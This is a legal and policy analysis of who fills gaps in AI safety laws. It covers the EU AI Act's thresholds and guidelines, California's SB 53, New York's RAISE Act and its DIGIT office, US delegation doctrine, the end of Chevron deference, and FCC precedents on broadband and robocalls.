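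Pistillo's analysis of internal use suggests another way to bring the incidents under the Act. On this reading, the exemption in Article 2(8) applies only before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. If employees in the EU were already using a system built on the model when the test took place, the provider may have put that system into service, and Recital 97 would then treat the model as placed on the market. Article 2(6) separately exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but Pistillo would not extend that exemption to work on products. The argument depends on who was using the models, where and for what, and the AI Office has to get that information from the companies.

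The Commission's most convincing argument is the one based on risk assessment, because it gives the word "development" in Article 55 an effect and does not require a test's legal character to change partway through. The difficulty is that Article 2(8) makes no exception for Article 55. A company facing a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover could reasonably object that the text gave it no clear warning. German judges had a similar concern about fairness when they acquitted people of stealing electricity.

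The AI Office will give the first practical answer by deciding whether to open a case. It could also issue guidance, and the Commission promised on its question-and-answer page to clarify further the duties that apply during development. But the European Commission describes its guidelines as not legally binding, and says that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Court would have to wait for a case, most likely from a company contesting a Commission decision. The Commission can amend the compute threshold but not the scope of the Act, so it cannot settle the question that way. Parliament and the Council could reword Article 2(8) for the future, but that would not settle what it meant in the summer of 2026.

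### Who may update each law

The EU divides residual lawmaking power by subject. The Commission must amend the AI Act's compute thresholds by delegated act when this is necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art", for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission judges when the need arises. It also issues guidelines on the meaning of the Act's terms.

These guidelines are not binding, but they can still settle a good deal. The Act did not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one, which affects the many firms that fine-tune models. In its guidelines, the Commission set the line at one third of the computing used to train the original. If a model was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company would become a provider if its modification took more than 10²⁵. The Commission also suggests 10²³ operations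 as a sign that a model is general-purpose. In both cases it put a Type II number where the legislature had left a Type I gap. Companies have good reason to follow these numbers, because the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

The voluntary code of practice spells out the duties for general-purpose models. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly 1,000 interested parties and government representatives took part. The code is not supposed to define the Act's key concepts or change its thresholds. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules through an implementing act, a binding measure on how to apply an EU law. For high-risk AI systems, the Act relies on harmonised standards.

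New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to fill gaps in the RAISE Act. But the power to implement a statute does not ordinarily include the power to change its numbers, so a new compute threshold would probably need an amendment.

California considered a stronger updating power and dropped it. Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, the Attorney General could have changed the definition of "large developer" through regulations, first by 1 January 2027 and then every year. The draft required the Attorney General to consider international and federal thresholds and to consult academics, industry and open-source developers. It also favoured simple definitions that outsiders could verify and that let a company know before training whether the law would apply to it. The Attorney General could not have used this power to bring in smaller developers or those well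 behind the frontier. If such developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to report to the legislature and propose a solution.

The final act replaced this power with a yearly report from California's Department of Technology. *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the department to advise on any changes to the act's definitions of frontier models and of the two tiers of developer. The power to make those changes went back to the legislature. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department's recommendations should reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, nearly the same test that the draft set for the Attorney General.

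| Law or draft | Body | What it can do about gaps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney General | Redefine "large developer" by regulation | Could not add smaller developers or those well behind the frontier |
| SB 53, final act | Department of Technology | Recommend new definitions every year | The legislature need not act |
| RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Write binding rules to implement the act | The rules must stay within the act |
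| AI Act, compute thresholds | European Commission | Amend them by delegated act | Does not extend to the Act's scope |
| AI Act, meaning of terms | European Commission | Publish guidelines | The Court of Justice has the last word |
| AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Independent experts and interested parties, with the AI Office's help | Draw up a code of practice | Voluntary, with no presumption of compliance |
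| AI Act, high-risk systems | European standards bodies | Write harmonised standards | The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses |

Federal proposals of 2026, including the Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, would assign the filling of gaps differently from the state laws. If Congress passed one of them and pre-empted state law, the federal arrangement could displace California's and New York's.

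### The legislature as gap-filler

Pistor and Xu would leave residual power with the legislature where lawmakers can describe the harmful actions in advance and where making new law after the event would be unfair. A gap in the EU's AI Act fits these conditions well. Article 5 is a closed list of banned practices, and it did not expressly cover systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. An amending regulation of July 2026 added these systems to the list, along with systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

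Legislators could describe this harm quite precisely. The ban on intimate images is limited to realistic depictions of identifiable people, and the preamble sets out exceptions for consent and for some medical uses. Since the ban also interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, there is a good case for elected representatives voting on it. The procedure began in 2025, the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading*, 2026), and the final regulation is dated 8 July.

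Even so, the legislature could not specify everything in a list. The ban also covers a system whose maker never intended it to produce such images, if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the maker has not taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. The preamble gives examples of these measures, such as filtering and training a model to refuse, but their adequacy depends on the particular system and the state of the art. The amendment closed a Type II gap and opened a smaller Type I gap, which regulators and courts will have to fill.

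California's decision to keep its definitions with the legislature is harder to justify on the theory's conditions. Lawmakers can describe a compute threshold in advance, but the right number goes out of date much sooner than a good description of theft or of an intimate image. Letting the Attorney General update the definition would not have been unfair, provided the new one applied only to future conduct. The draft even called for definitions that companies could check before they started training.

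Acting through the legislature takes longer. An Attorney General's regulation could have been ready by 1 January 2027, when the department's first recommendation is due. If the legislature passed a bill on that recommendation during 2027, it would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. At the hypothetical rate of progress in the earlier example, a year's delay would let a developer reach the same abilities with a third of the computing. The legislature could avoid some of the delay by passing an urgency statute, which takes effect at once but requires a two-thirds vote in each house. The Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, though the later concessions suggest that agreement on the details was harder to reach.

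California's choice is still defensible. A definition decides which companies must bear the law's costs, and voters can hold legislators responsible for that decision. If the Attorney General had been given power over the definition, the only official who can sue for penalties would also have had a say in who could be sued, and Pistor and Xu admit that this combination of powers is uncomfortable. These objections are weaker against giving the power to the Department of Technology, which does not bring the cases and will have done the analysis anyway.

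A larger problem is that the annual report doesn't have to cover the list of critical safety incidents, where the hacking cases exposed a gap. The department must review only the definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model". The Attorney General's power in the July draft had the same limitation, so keeping it would not have solved this problem.

Beginning in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will also send the legislature a yearly summary of critical safety incidents. The summary will cover only events that meet the act's definition. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold, but it has no comparable provision for events outside the four categories. Legislators will have to learn about those events from the companies' own disclosures, the press or other regulators. Governor Newsom's November 2026 proposals for state-set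 safety standards would give a public body more say over what companies must do, but they would not by themselves add to the list of incidents.

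## Agency rulemaking

An agency can deal with a gap in several ways, but only rulemaking changes the law for a whole industry at once. For example, the incident lists in California and New York do not clearly cover an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone. An agency with rulemaking power could require every large developer to report such break-ins from a set date. It could instead publish guidance on what it takes "loss of control" to mean, which would not bind companies, though ignoring it would be risky. In an adjudication, it would decide whether one company broke the law over one break-in, and the order would bind only that company, though competitors would read it. It could also announce an enforcement policy, such as pursuing break-ins at hospitals first, which would not change anyone's legal duties.

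### From proposal to binding rule

Federal agencies in the United States mostly make rules under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes its proposal and the legal authority for it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone may comment. The act sets no minimum period for comments, but agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days. The agency must then answer the significant objections, explain its choices and publish the final rule, normally at least 30 days before it takes effect. If the final version differs too much from what the proposal led people to expect, the agency must ask for comments again. Companies harmed by the rule can challenge it in court, for instance by arguing that the agency exceeded its power or gave reasons that do not fit the evidence.

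State agencies work under similar statutes. When Colorado's attorney general proposed rules on chatbots and on the use of AI to make consequential decisions, business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for changes, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. They said the rules might conflict with existing laws and gave companies too little time to prepare.

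A federal agency can issue a rule without prior notice and comment if it has "good cause", meaning that those steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Often it issues an interim final rule, which is binding immediately while the agency collects comments and decides whether to revise it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies published about 35 percent of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without a prior proposal. But courts review claims of good cause. In 2012 a federal appeals court threw out an interim rule on truck-engine pollution because the claimed emergency was one manufacturer's failure to meet a limit it had known about for years. An agency that has watched an AI risk grow for a year may also have trouble showing good cause.

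In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule controlling exports of advanced chips and of the weights of some models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The department relied on an exemption for export controls, so it did not need to show good cause. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, after a change of president, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

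In the EU, the Commission makes binding general rules through delegated acts and implementing acts. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act or take the power back. An implementing act cannot change the law it applies, and the Commission usually adopts one only after a committee of officials from the member states has voted. Commission guidelines do not bind companies, but they restrict the Commission. In a 2005 case about a cartel of pipe makers, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its published practice without reasons compatible with equal treatment.

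| Instrument | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|
| US rule after notice and comment | Yes, every company it describes |
| US interim final rule | Yes, at once, though the agency may revise it after comments |
| US guidance or enforcement policy | No |
| US agency order in a single case | Only the companies in the case |
| EU delegated act | Yes, if Parliament and the Council do not object |
| EU implementing act | Yes, but it cannot amend the law |
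| Commission decision on one provider | Only that provider |
| Commission guidelines | No |

A decision on one provider can still have large effects, because the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, as Stan reported when the Commission's enforcement powers began.

### Speed and early warning

The argument for letting agencies fill gaps depends on four claims: AI capabilities change faster than legislatures act, a regulator can identify dangers before they cause harm, a legislature can lawfully give the regulator power to respond, and the regulator will use that power. All four must be true, because even a fast and well-informed agency can't fill the gaps if a court strikes down its rules or it never writes any.

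Legislatures have been slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The British government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of frontier AI, but had not done so when Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, proposed a flexible regulator that would apply broad principles to the most advanced systems. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that governments have tended to wait for a catastrophe. The United States, for example, created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon.

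But agencies can be slow too. Mark and Scher believe the government could lawfully require approval before a company releases a dangerous model, but they warn that administrative procedure may be too burdensome for a field that moves this fast, and they expect the constraints on rulemaking to be the largest obstacle to such a scheme. A legislature can remove some of the delay by authorising emergency rules that expire after a few months. Such rules work well enough for changing a number or adding a reporting duty, but they would help much less with a full licensing system, which companies would have reason to fight at every stage.

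The claim that agencies can catch problems early depends on what they are allowed to inspect. Large developers must send risk summaries to California and New York, which may alert officials to a problem before a model reaches the public, but the developers write these summaries themselves. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop, in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), that even the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had limited access to company information and only a few days for their review. Proponents of agencies can reply that bank supervisors dealt with the same problem by sending in examiners. The EU's AI Office has a comparable power to demand access to a model. New York's office does not, so the claim is stronger for the EU than for New York.

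### How much power a legislature may hand over

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has let Congress share it with agencies if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Court has struck down statutes for lacking such a principle in only one year, 1935. One of those statutes let the president approve codes of fair competition written by trade groups.

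*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) confirmed how lenient the test is. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies and broadcasters, to collect contributions from telecommunications companies. The money subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The statute set no rate or maximum amount, and an appeals court held the scheme unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. She concluded that it had, because the statute described who must pay, whom the money should help and which services qualify. It also required "sufficient" funding, which the majority read as a ceiling as well as a floor, so the FCC could not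 raise more than the programmes needed. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in dissent that Congress had given away its power to tax.

A statute that lets an agency reduce a defined catastrophic risk from frontier models should pass this test. The greater danger is that the statute may be vague about whether the agency has the power at all. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear wording before they accept that Congress gave an agency authority over a matter of vast importance. Mark and Scher conclude that federal agencies would need a new law from Congress to run an approval scheme.

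By contrast, Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union reserves the "essential elements" of a subject for the legislature, and requires any law that delegates power to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled a decision on sea border patrols that the Council had adopted under a power to fill in details. The decision allowed border guards to stop and search ships, and the Court held that the legislature had to make such rules because they involved political choices and interfered with fundamental rights. By the same reasoning, the Commission could probably adjust which models count as most advanced, but not create a licensing system for AI research.

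A clause on updating a compute threshold might read as follows:

> The office may by rule change the compute figure in this act if it finds, on evidence it publishes, that the figure no longer separates models that could materially contribute to a catastrophic risk from those that could not. The office may not set the figure below 10²⁵ operations. A new figure applies only to training that begins after the rule takes effect. This power ends after five years unless the legislature renews it.

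The opening sentence grants the power explicitly and, together with a statutory definition of catastrophic risk, supplies the policy that American courts look for. A judge can check the agency's rule against the minimum figure. The five-year limit meets the EU's requirement to define the power's duration, and the sentence on future training gives companies fair warning. The statute would also need a penalty for breaking the rule so that the agency could enforce it.

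### The EU's compute threshold

The Commission's power to change the AI Act's compute threshold has most of these features. It lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act changing the threshold. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If the Commission adopted an act on 1 February 2027, the act could apply from about the start of May, or from August if either institution extended the period.

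The Act's instruction to "reflect the state of the art" leaves unclear whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. Suppose again that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. Matching the abilities of a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in August 2024 would then take a ninth of that, about 1.1 × 10²⁴, in August 2026. The Commission would have to lower the threshold to that level to keep covering models with the same abilities. But companies also train with more compute each year, and the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold so that it covers only those models.

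This looks like a political choice, and a company might argue that it is too essential to delegate. That argument would probably fail because the number only creates a presumption, and the legislature wrote the actual test into the Act.

The Commission does not appear to have used the power by early December 2026. It has preferred to issue guidelines, and it may see little urgency because it can individually designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. But to do that it must know enough about the model, whereas a lower threshold would oblige the provider to notify it. The AI Office is at least collecting relevant evidence. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that on 16 November the Office presented a review of technological developments to the Act's advisory forum, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

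### What New York's office can and cannot do

New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) does not appear to have proposed any substantive rules yet. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, only on 21 September 2026 (Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act in court (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services. DWT's lawyers say the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, and they expect that it may seek a similar role in AI.

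The act, in the text from the New York State Senate, gives DIGIT two rulemaking powers. DIGIT may adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act, and it "may consider" additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, for instance about what happens after a critical safety incident.

With the general power, DIGIT could close some Type I gaps. It could define "loss of control", or spell out what a safety framework must contain to describe a company's methods "in detail", as the act requires. Violating such a rule could lead to penalties, because the attorney general can already seek them when a large developer fails to publish a compliant document.

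The power over reporting might even close the gap that the hacking incidents exposed. DIGIT cannot delete the words "death or bodily injury" from the definition of a critical safety incident, but it could create a separate duty to report break-ins that injure nobody. A company could object that "may consider" does not mean "may impose", or that the act's examples all concern information about incidents and frameworks that the act already covers. The first objection seems weak, because the sentence appears in a section headed "rulemaking authority" and would otherwise have no effect. The second is more serious, although the act introduces its examples with "including but not limited to". Enforcement is also uncertain, because the penalty for failing to report an incident refers to the act's own list, so the attorney general would have to treat the new report as a document that the act requires.

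New York normally requires at least 60 days for comments, so a rule proposed in early January 2027 could become binding in March at the earliest. Emergency rules can take effect at once, but lapse after 90 days unless the agency renews them. Some improvements don't need a rule. The act lets DIGIT pass reports to other government bodies, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

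DIGIT cannot change the act's compute and revenue thresholds, and the act gives it no evident power to ban a dangerous model. A bill known as RAISE Act 2.0, which two state legislators introduced at the end of October, would fill some of these gaps. According to StateScoop, it would let DIGIT limit the compute that developers use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. It would require independent examiners, licensed by the state, to assess companies' safety practices. It would also cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, which would bring in well-funded developers that have not yet released a product and may have little revenue.

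If DIGIT tried to get the same results by rule, New York's own limits on delegation would apply, since *Consumers' Research* concerns only Congress. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's ban on smoking in many indoor public places, although a statute let the council deal with any matter affecting public health. The council had weighed health against economic costs on its own, written the rules from scratch, and acted after the legislature repeatedly failed to agree on a bill. A compute limit made by rule would have much the same faults. Even the reporting duty would be safer if DIGIT adopted it soon. RAISE Act 2.0 contains a related duty to report significant increases in a model's risk within 72 hours, and if the bill fails, companies could argue that legislators had considered the idea and not agreed to it.

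### Powers that agencies leave unused

An agency may also have the power it needs and barely use it. In 1994 Congress instructed the Federal Reserve to prohibit mortgage practices that it found unfair or deceptive. In 2001 the Fed made a limited rule that extended special protections to more high-cost loans by lowering the interest rate and fee thresholds. Lenders adjusted their terms to stay just below the new thresholds, and by late 2005 the protections covered only about 1 percent of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit). The Fed did not adopt broad rules, such as requiring lenders to check that borrowers could repay higher-priced loans, until July 2008, after the subprime market had collapsed.

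The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, called this a "pivotal failure" in 2011. The Fed's general counsel told it that officials could not think of all the details needed to single out bad loans, and worried that a broad rule would stop legitimate ones too. The Fed had residual lawmaking power, but the same difficulty that makes statutes incomplete held it back. It had a clear mandate to deal with predatory loans whether or not they would bring down the banks, and in 2010 Congress moved the power to a new consumer agency. Better rules might still not have prevented the crisis. Four of the ten commissioners dissented, and three of them put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble.

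Officials at DIGIT or the AI Office could easily reason as the Fed did. An overly broad rule might block a useful model, and the developer would complain at once, but nobody can point to the accident that a good rule prevented. Courts offer only limited help. A US federal court can order an agency to act only if the law requires a specific step, and most of DIGIT's powers are discretionary. In the EU, Sweden won a case against the Commission in 2015 for failing to adopt a delegated act on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but that law had set a deadline of December 2013. The AI Act requires the Commission to update the compute threshold "when necessary" but sets no deadline.

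Agencies sometimes miss the deadlines that statutes set. In 2010 Congress gave six financial regulators nine months to write a joint rule on bankers' bonuses, and they still had not finished it in 2025. A more reliable method is to write a default into the statute that applies if the agency does nothing. When Congress amended the hazardous waste law in 1984, it banned companies from burying untreated waste after set dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards by then. Companies that wanted to keep using landfills needed the agency to act, and it finished the last group of standards in May 1990, when the final ban was due to begin. An AI statute could similarly lower its compute threshold by a fixed factor every year unless the agency publishes reasons for choosing a different figure.

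## When agencies and courts disagree: the record in telecommunications

An agency that uses its power promptly can still lose if a company persuades a court that the statute means something else. The result depends on deference, which is a court's acceptance of an agency's reading of a statute in place of its own. American federal courts practised a strong form of deference from 1984 until the Supreme Court ended it in 2024. Telecommunications is a good field for comparing the two periods because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has spent decades applying old definitions to new technology, and judges have reviewed one of its recurring decisions under both the old rule and the new one.

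### From Chevron to Loper Bright

A federal law required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of air pollution. In 1981 the Environmental Protection Agency decided that a whole factory could count as one source, so a company could replace a single boiler without a permit if the factory's total emissions did not rise. An environmental group objected, but in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) the Supreme Court sided with the agency and set a two-step test. A judge first used the ordinary methods of interpretation to see whether Congress had settled the question. If Congress had not, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency in charge, even if the judge would have preferred another.

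The justices later explained *Chevron* as a presumption that Congress wants agencies to resolve ambiguities in the laws they administer. In Pistor and Xu's terms, the decision gave agencies residual lawmaking power by default.

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Herring fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay for observers the government can require on their boats, and lower courts had upheld the rule under *Chevron*. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". He reasoned that Congress often leaves ambiguities by accident, so an ambiguity is poor evidence that it wanted an agency to decide. Judges have to settle on the best reading of an unclear statute when no agency is involved,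 and Roberts saw no reason for them to do otherwise when one is.

Congress can still give an agency discretion in the text of a statute. Roberts cited a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that term in its regulations. Congress can also let an agency fill in details, or tell it to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then decides how far the power extends and whether the agency reasoned soundly, but leaves the choice within those limits to the agency. Courts also still defer to an agency's findings of fact.

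Where Congress has delegated no authority to an agency, judges may still give weight to the agency's reading of a law if it is careful, well reasoned and consistent. Lawyers call this *Skidmore* weight, after a 1944 case, and disagree about how much it should count. The law professor Cass Sunstein expects it to become more important. Mulvey and Pepson argue in *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026) that an agency's view counts only as evidence of what the words meant when Congress enacted them. Mulvey was lead counsel for the fishing companies, but recent decisions give the argument some support. In 2025, for instance, the Supreme Court upheld a rule on kits for assembling guns partly because the firearms bureau had long read the law similarly. If Mulvey and Pepson are right, an agency's reading will help it least when a technology is new, because officials had no view of that technology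 when the law passed.

An agency can lose deference and still win its case. In July 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island upheld the observer rule again, this time because the fisheries statute gives the agency broad discretion. According to Mulvey and Pepson, the companies involved appealed that September.

The major questions doctrine constrains agencies more tightly, because it requires clear statutory wording for powers of vast importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject an Environmental Protection Agency plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. The agency had based the plan on a little-used clause of the Clean Air Act. The doctrine already limited *Chevron*, and it still applies after *Loper Bright*. If an AI office had power to define reportable incidents and used it to require a licence for every large training run, the requirement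 would be easy to challenge under the doctrine.

### Four classifications of broadband

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes two classes of service. A "telecommunications service" carries information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing it, as a telephone line does. An "information service" offers a capability for storing, retrieving or processing information by means of telecommunications. The FCC must treat telecommunications providers as common carriers, which have to charge just and reasonable rates and let other networks connect to theirs, but it may not treat information services that way.

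The two classes resemble those the FCC created in 1980 for telephone calls and for data processing over telephone wires. Congress did not specify which class broadband internet belongs to. A broadband line carries a customer's data unchanged, but it also lets the customer retrieve and store information, so both definitions seem to fit.

In 2002 the FCC classified broadband from cable companies as an information service. An appeals court rejected this because it had read the Communications Act differently in an earlier case, to which the FCC was not a party. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the statute was ambiguous, that the FCC's reading was reasonable, and that an earlier court ruling could override it only if the court had found the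 statute unambiguous. The FCC could also change its reading later if it explained why, and a change of administration could be a reason to reconsider.

Justice Antonin Scalia thought the FCC's reading implausible. He compared the cable companies to a pizzeria that says it doesn't deliver but will bring a pizza to your house. In 2020 Justice Clarence Thomas disowned the majority opinion he had written in *Brand X*.

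The classification became more important when the FCC took up net neutrality, the policy that broadband companies should not block, slow down or otherwise discriminate against lawful websites and services. The FCC first tried to impose these rules without reclassifying broadband, but in 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that it could impose them only on common carriers. After that, the FCC had to classify broadband as a telecommunications service if it wanted to impose net neutrality.

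| FCC order | President | Class given to broadband | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable only) | George W. Bush | Information service | Upheld in 2005, with deference |
| 2015 | Obama | Telecommunications service | Upheld in 2016, with deference |
| 2018 | Trump | Information service | Upheld in 2019, with deference |
| 2024 | Biden | Telecommunications service | Struck down in 2025, without deference |

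The FCC adopted its 2024 order in April, two months before *Loper Bright*. Industry associations sued in several places, and a judicial panel assigned the cases to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. In August 2024 the court suspended the order, reasoning that net neutrality was probably a major question. Its final decision, *In re MCP No. 185*, came on 2 January 2025 and rested on the best reading of the 1996 act rather than on that doctrine. The FCC had argued that a broadband company is a mere conduit for data. The court held that such a company offers customers the capability to acquire, store and use information, which makes broadband an information service.

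*Loper Bright* had left the results of old *Chevron* cases in place, so the industry argued that *Brand X* already settled the matter. The Sixth Circuit disagreed because *Brand X* had upheld a different order. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) concludes from this that a ruling upholding an order under *Chevron* may protect that order but does not protect a new one, even if the agency uses the same legal theory.

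The reversals of 2015, 2018 and 2024 each followed a change of president. Expertise does not explain them, because broadband technology did not change that much in nine years. A defender of deference can reply that elections are supposed to change policy. That is a fair point about net neutrality, on which voters and parties disagree, but it is a weaker defence of changing an entire industry's legal category three times under an unchanged statute, especially when companies were investing in networks meant to last for decades.

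Without deference, one reading of the statute should last longer, perhaps too long. The Sixth Circuit looked for the ordinary meaning of words that Congress chose in 1996, when most people reached the internet by dialling a telephone number. If that meaning fits modern broadband poorly, the FCC can no longer correct it, and Congress has not done so. A 2022 bill that would have expressly classified broadband as a telecommunications service did not pass. A future FCC could still issue another order, and another appeals court might review it, but only the Supreme Court or Congress can settle the question for the whole country.

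The decision also moved the dispute to the states. California, Washington and New York have their own net neutrality measures. The Congressional Research Service considers it unlikely that the FCC could override them, because appeals courts have held that the agency cannot pre-empt state rules in an area it has no authority to regulate. If an AI agency lost a similar case, companies might face several state rules instead of one federal rule.

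### A verb, a dialling machine and a cloned voice

Agencies could lose on the wording of a statute even while *Chevron* was in force. The Communications Act of 1934 required telephone companies to file their prices with the FCC, but let the FCC "modify" the requirement. As long-distance competition grew, the FCC made filing optional for every long-distance company except AT&T, the dominant one. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that to "modify" means to make moderate changes. Exempting most long-distance companies from the statute's central duty was not moderate, so the majority saw no ambiguity that called for deference. Two years later, Congress gave the FCC a separate power to stop applying provisions it found unnecessary, and the FCC used it to end the filing of most long-distance prices.

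The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 is an example of Type II incompleteness. It restricts calls from automatic diallers, which it defines as equipment that can store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them. Telemarketers at the time used such machines, which sometimes tied up hospital and emergency lines. Later, companies mostly dialled from stored customer lists. The FCC read the definition to include some of these newer systems.

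*Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) concerned Noah Duguid, who kept receiving text messages about logins to a Facebook account, although he had none. All nine justices agreed that Facebook's system was not an automatic dialler under the statute, because it texted stored numbers without using a random or sequential number generator. A broader reading might have covered every smartphone, with damages of $500 or more for each unlawful call. The justices had good reason to fear that result, but their reading left much of modern automated calling outside the definition, because the industry stopped using the mechanism Congress had described.

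The same act's limits on calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent have aged much better. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The FCC had been studying AI and unwanted calls since November 2023. On 2 February it adopted a ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the act, and it published the ruling on 8 February with immediate effect, 18 days after the calls. No new legislation was necessary, because "artificial" describes what the listener hears, however the machine produces it.

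A court could still disagree with that ruling. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), a medical practice sued over unsolicited advertising faxes from 2009 and 2010, for which the 1991 act sets damages of at least $500 each. An office of the FCC ruled in 2019 that the act did not cover faxes received through online services. The trial judge felt bound by the ruling and removed recipients who used such services from the case. Seven federal appeals courts had held that trial judges must follow FCC orders of this kind, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025).

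The reason was the Hobbs Act, which gives appeals courts exclusive power to determine the validity of most FCC orders and requires challengers to sue within 60 days (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?*, 2025). On 20 June 2025 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the Act does not bind a trial court to the agency's interpretation in a later civil enforcement case. The trial judge must interpret the underlying statute independently and give the agency's view appropriate respect (SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*).

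A company that follows an FCC reading can therefore no longer assume that the reading will protect it in a lawsuit years later. The ruling on AI voices is probably safe, since it is hard to argue that a synthetic voice is not artificial, but readings that depend more on the FCC's judgement are less secure. The effect extends beyond telecommunications, because the Hobbs Act also covers certain orders of other agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Transportation, according to Kelley Drye's *Another Crack in the Agency Armor*.

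### What the loss of deference gains and costs

AI came up when the Supreme Court heard the fishing cases in January 2024. In the transcript of *Relentless v. Department of Commerce* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan asks counsel to imagine that Congress has passed a law on AI. She says the law will have gaps because Congress "can hardly see a week in the future", and that Congress would want people who know about AI to fill them. Roman Martinez, counsel for one of the fishing companies, replies that Congress can delegate some policy choices to an agency, but that interpreting what it has enacted is the courts' job.

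Kagan's dissent in *Loper Bright* gives examples of questions judges will now have to decide, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under drug law. Agencies see many related cases, report to an elected president, and employ specialists who can answer such questions. Roberts answered that specialists can still explain the science to a judge, who will often find the explanation persuasive. This works fairly well for facts, but less well when the statute has two sensible readings and the choice between them depends on how much risk the public should bear.

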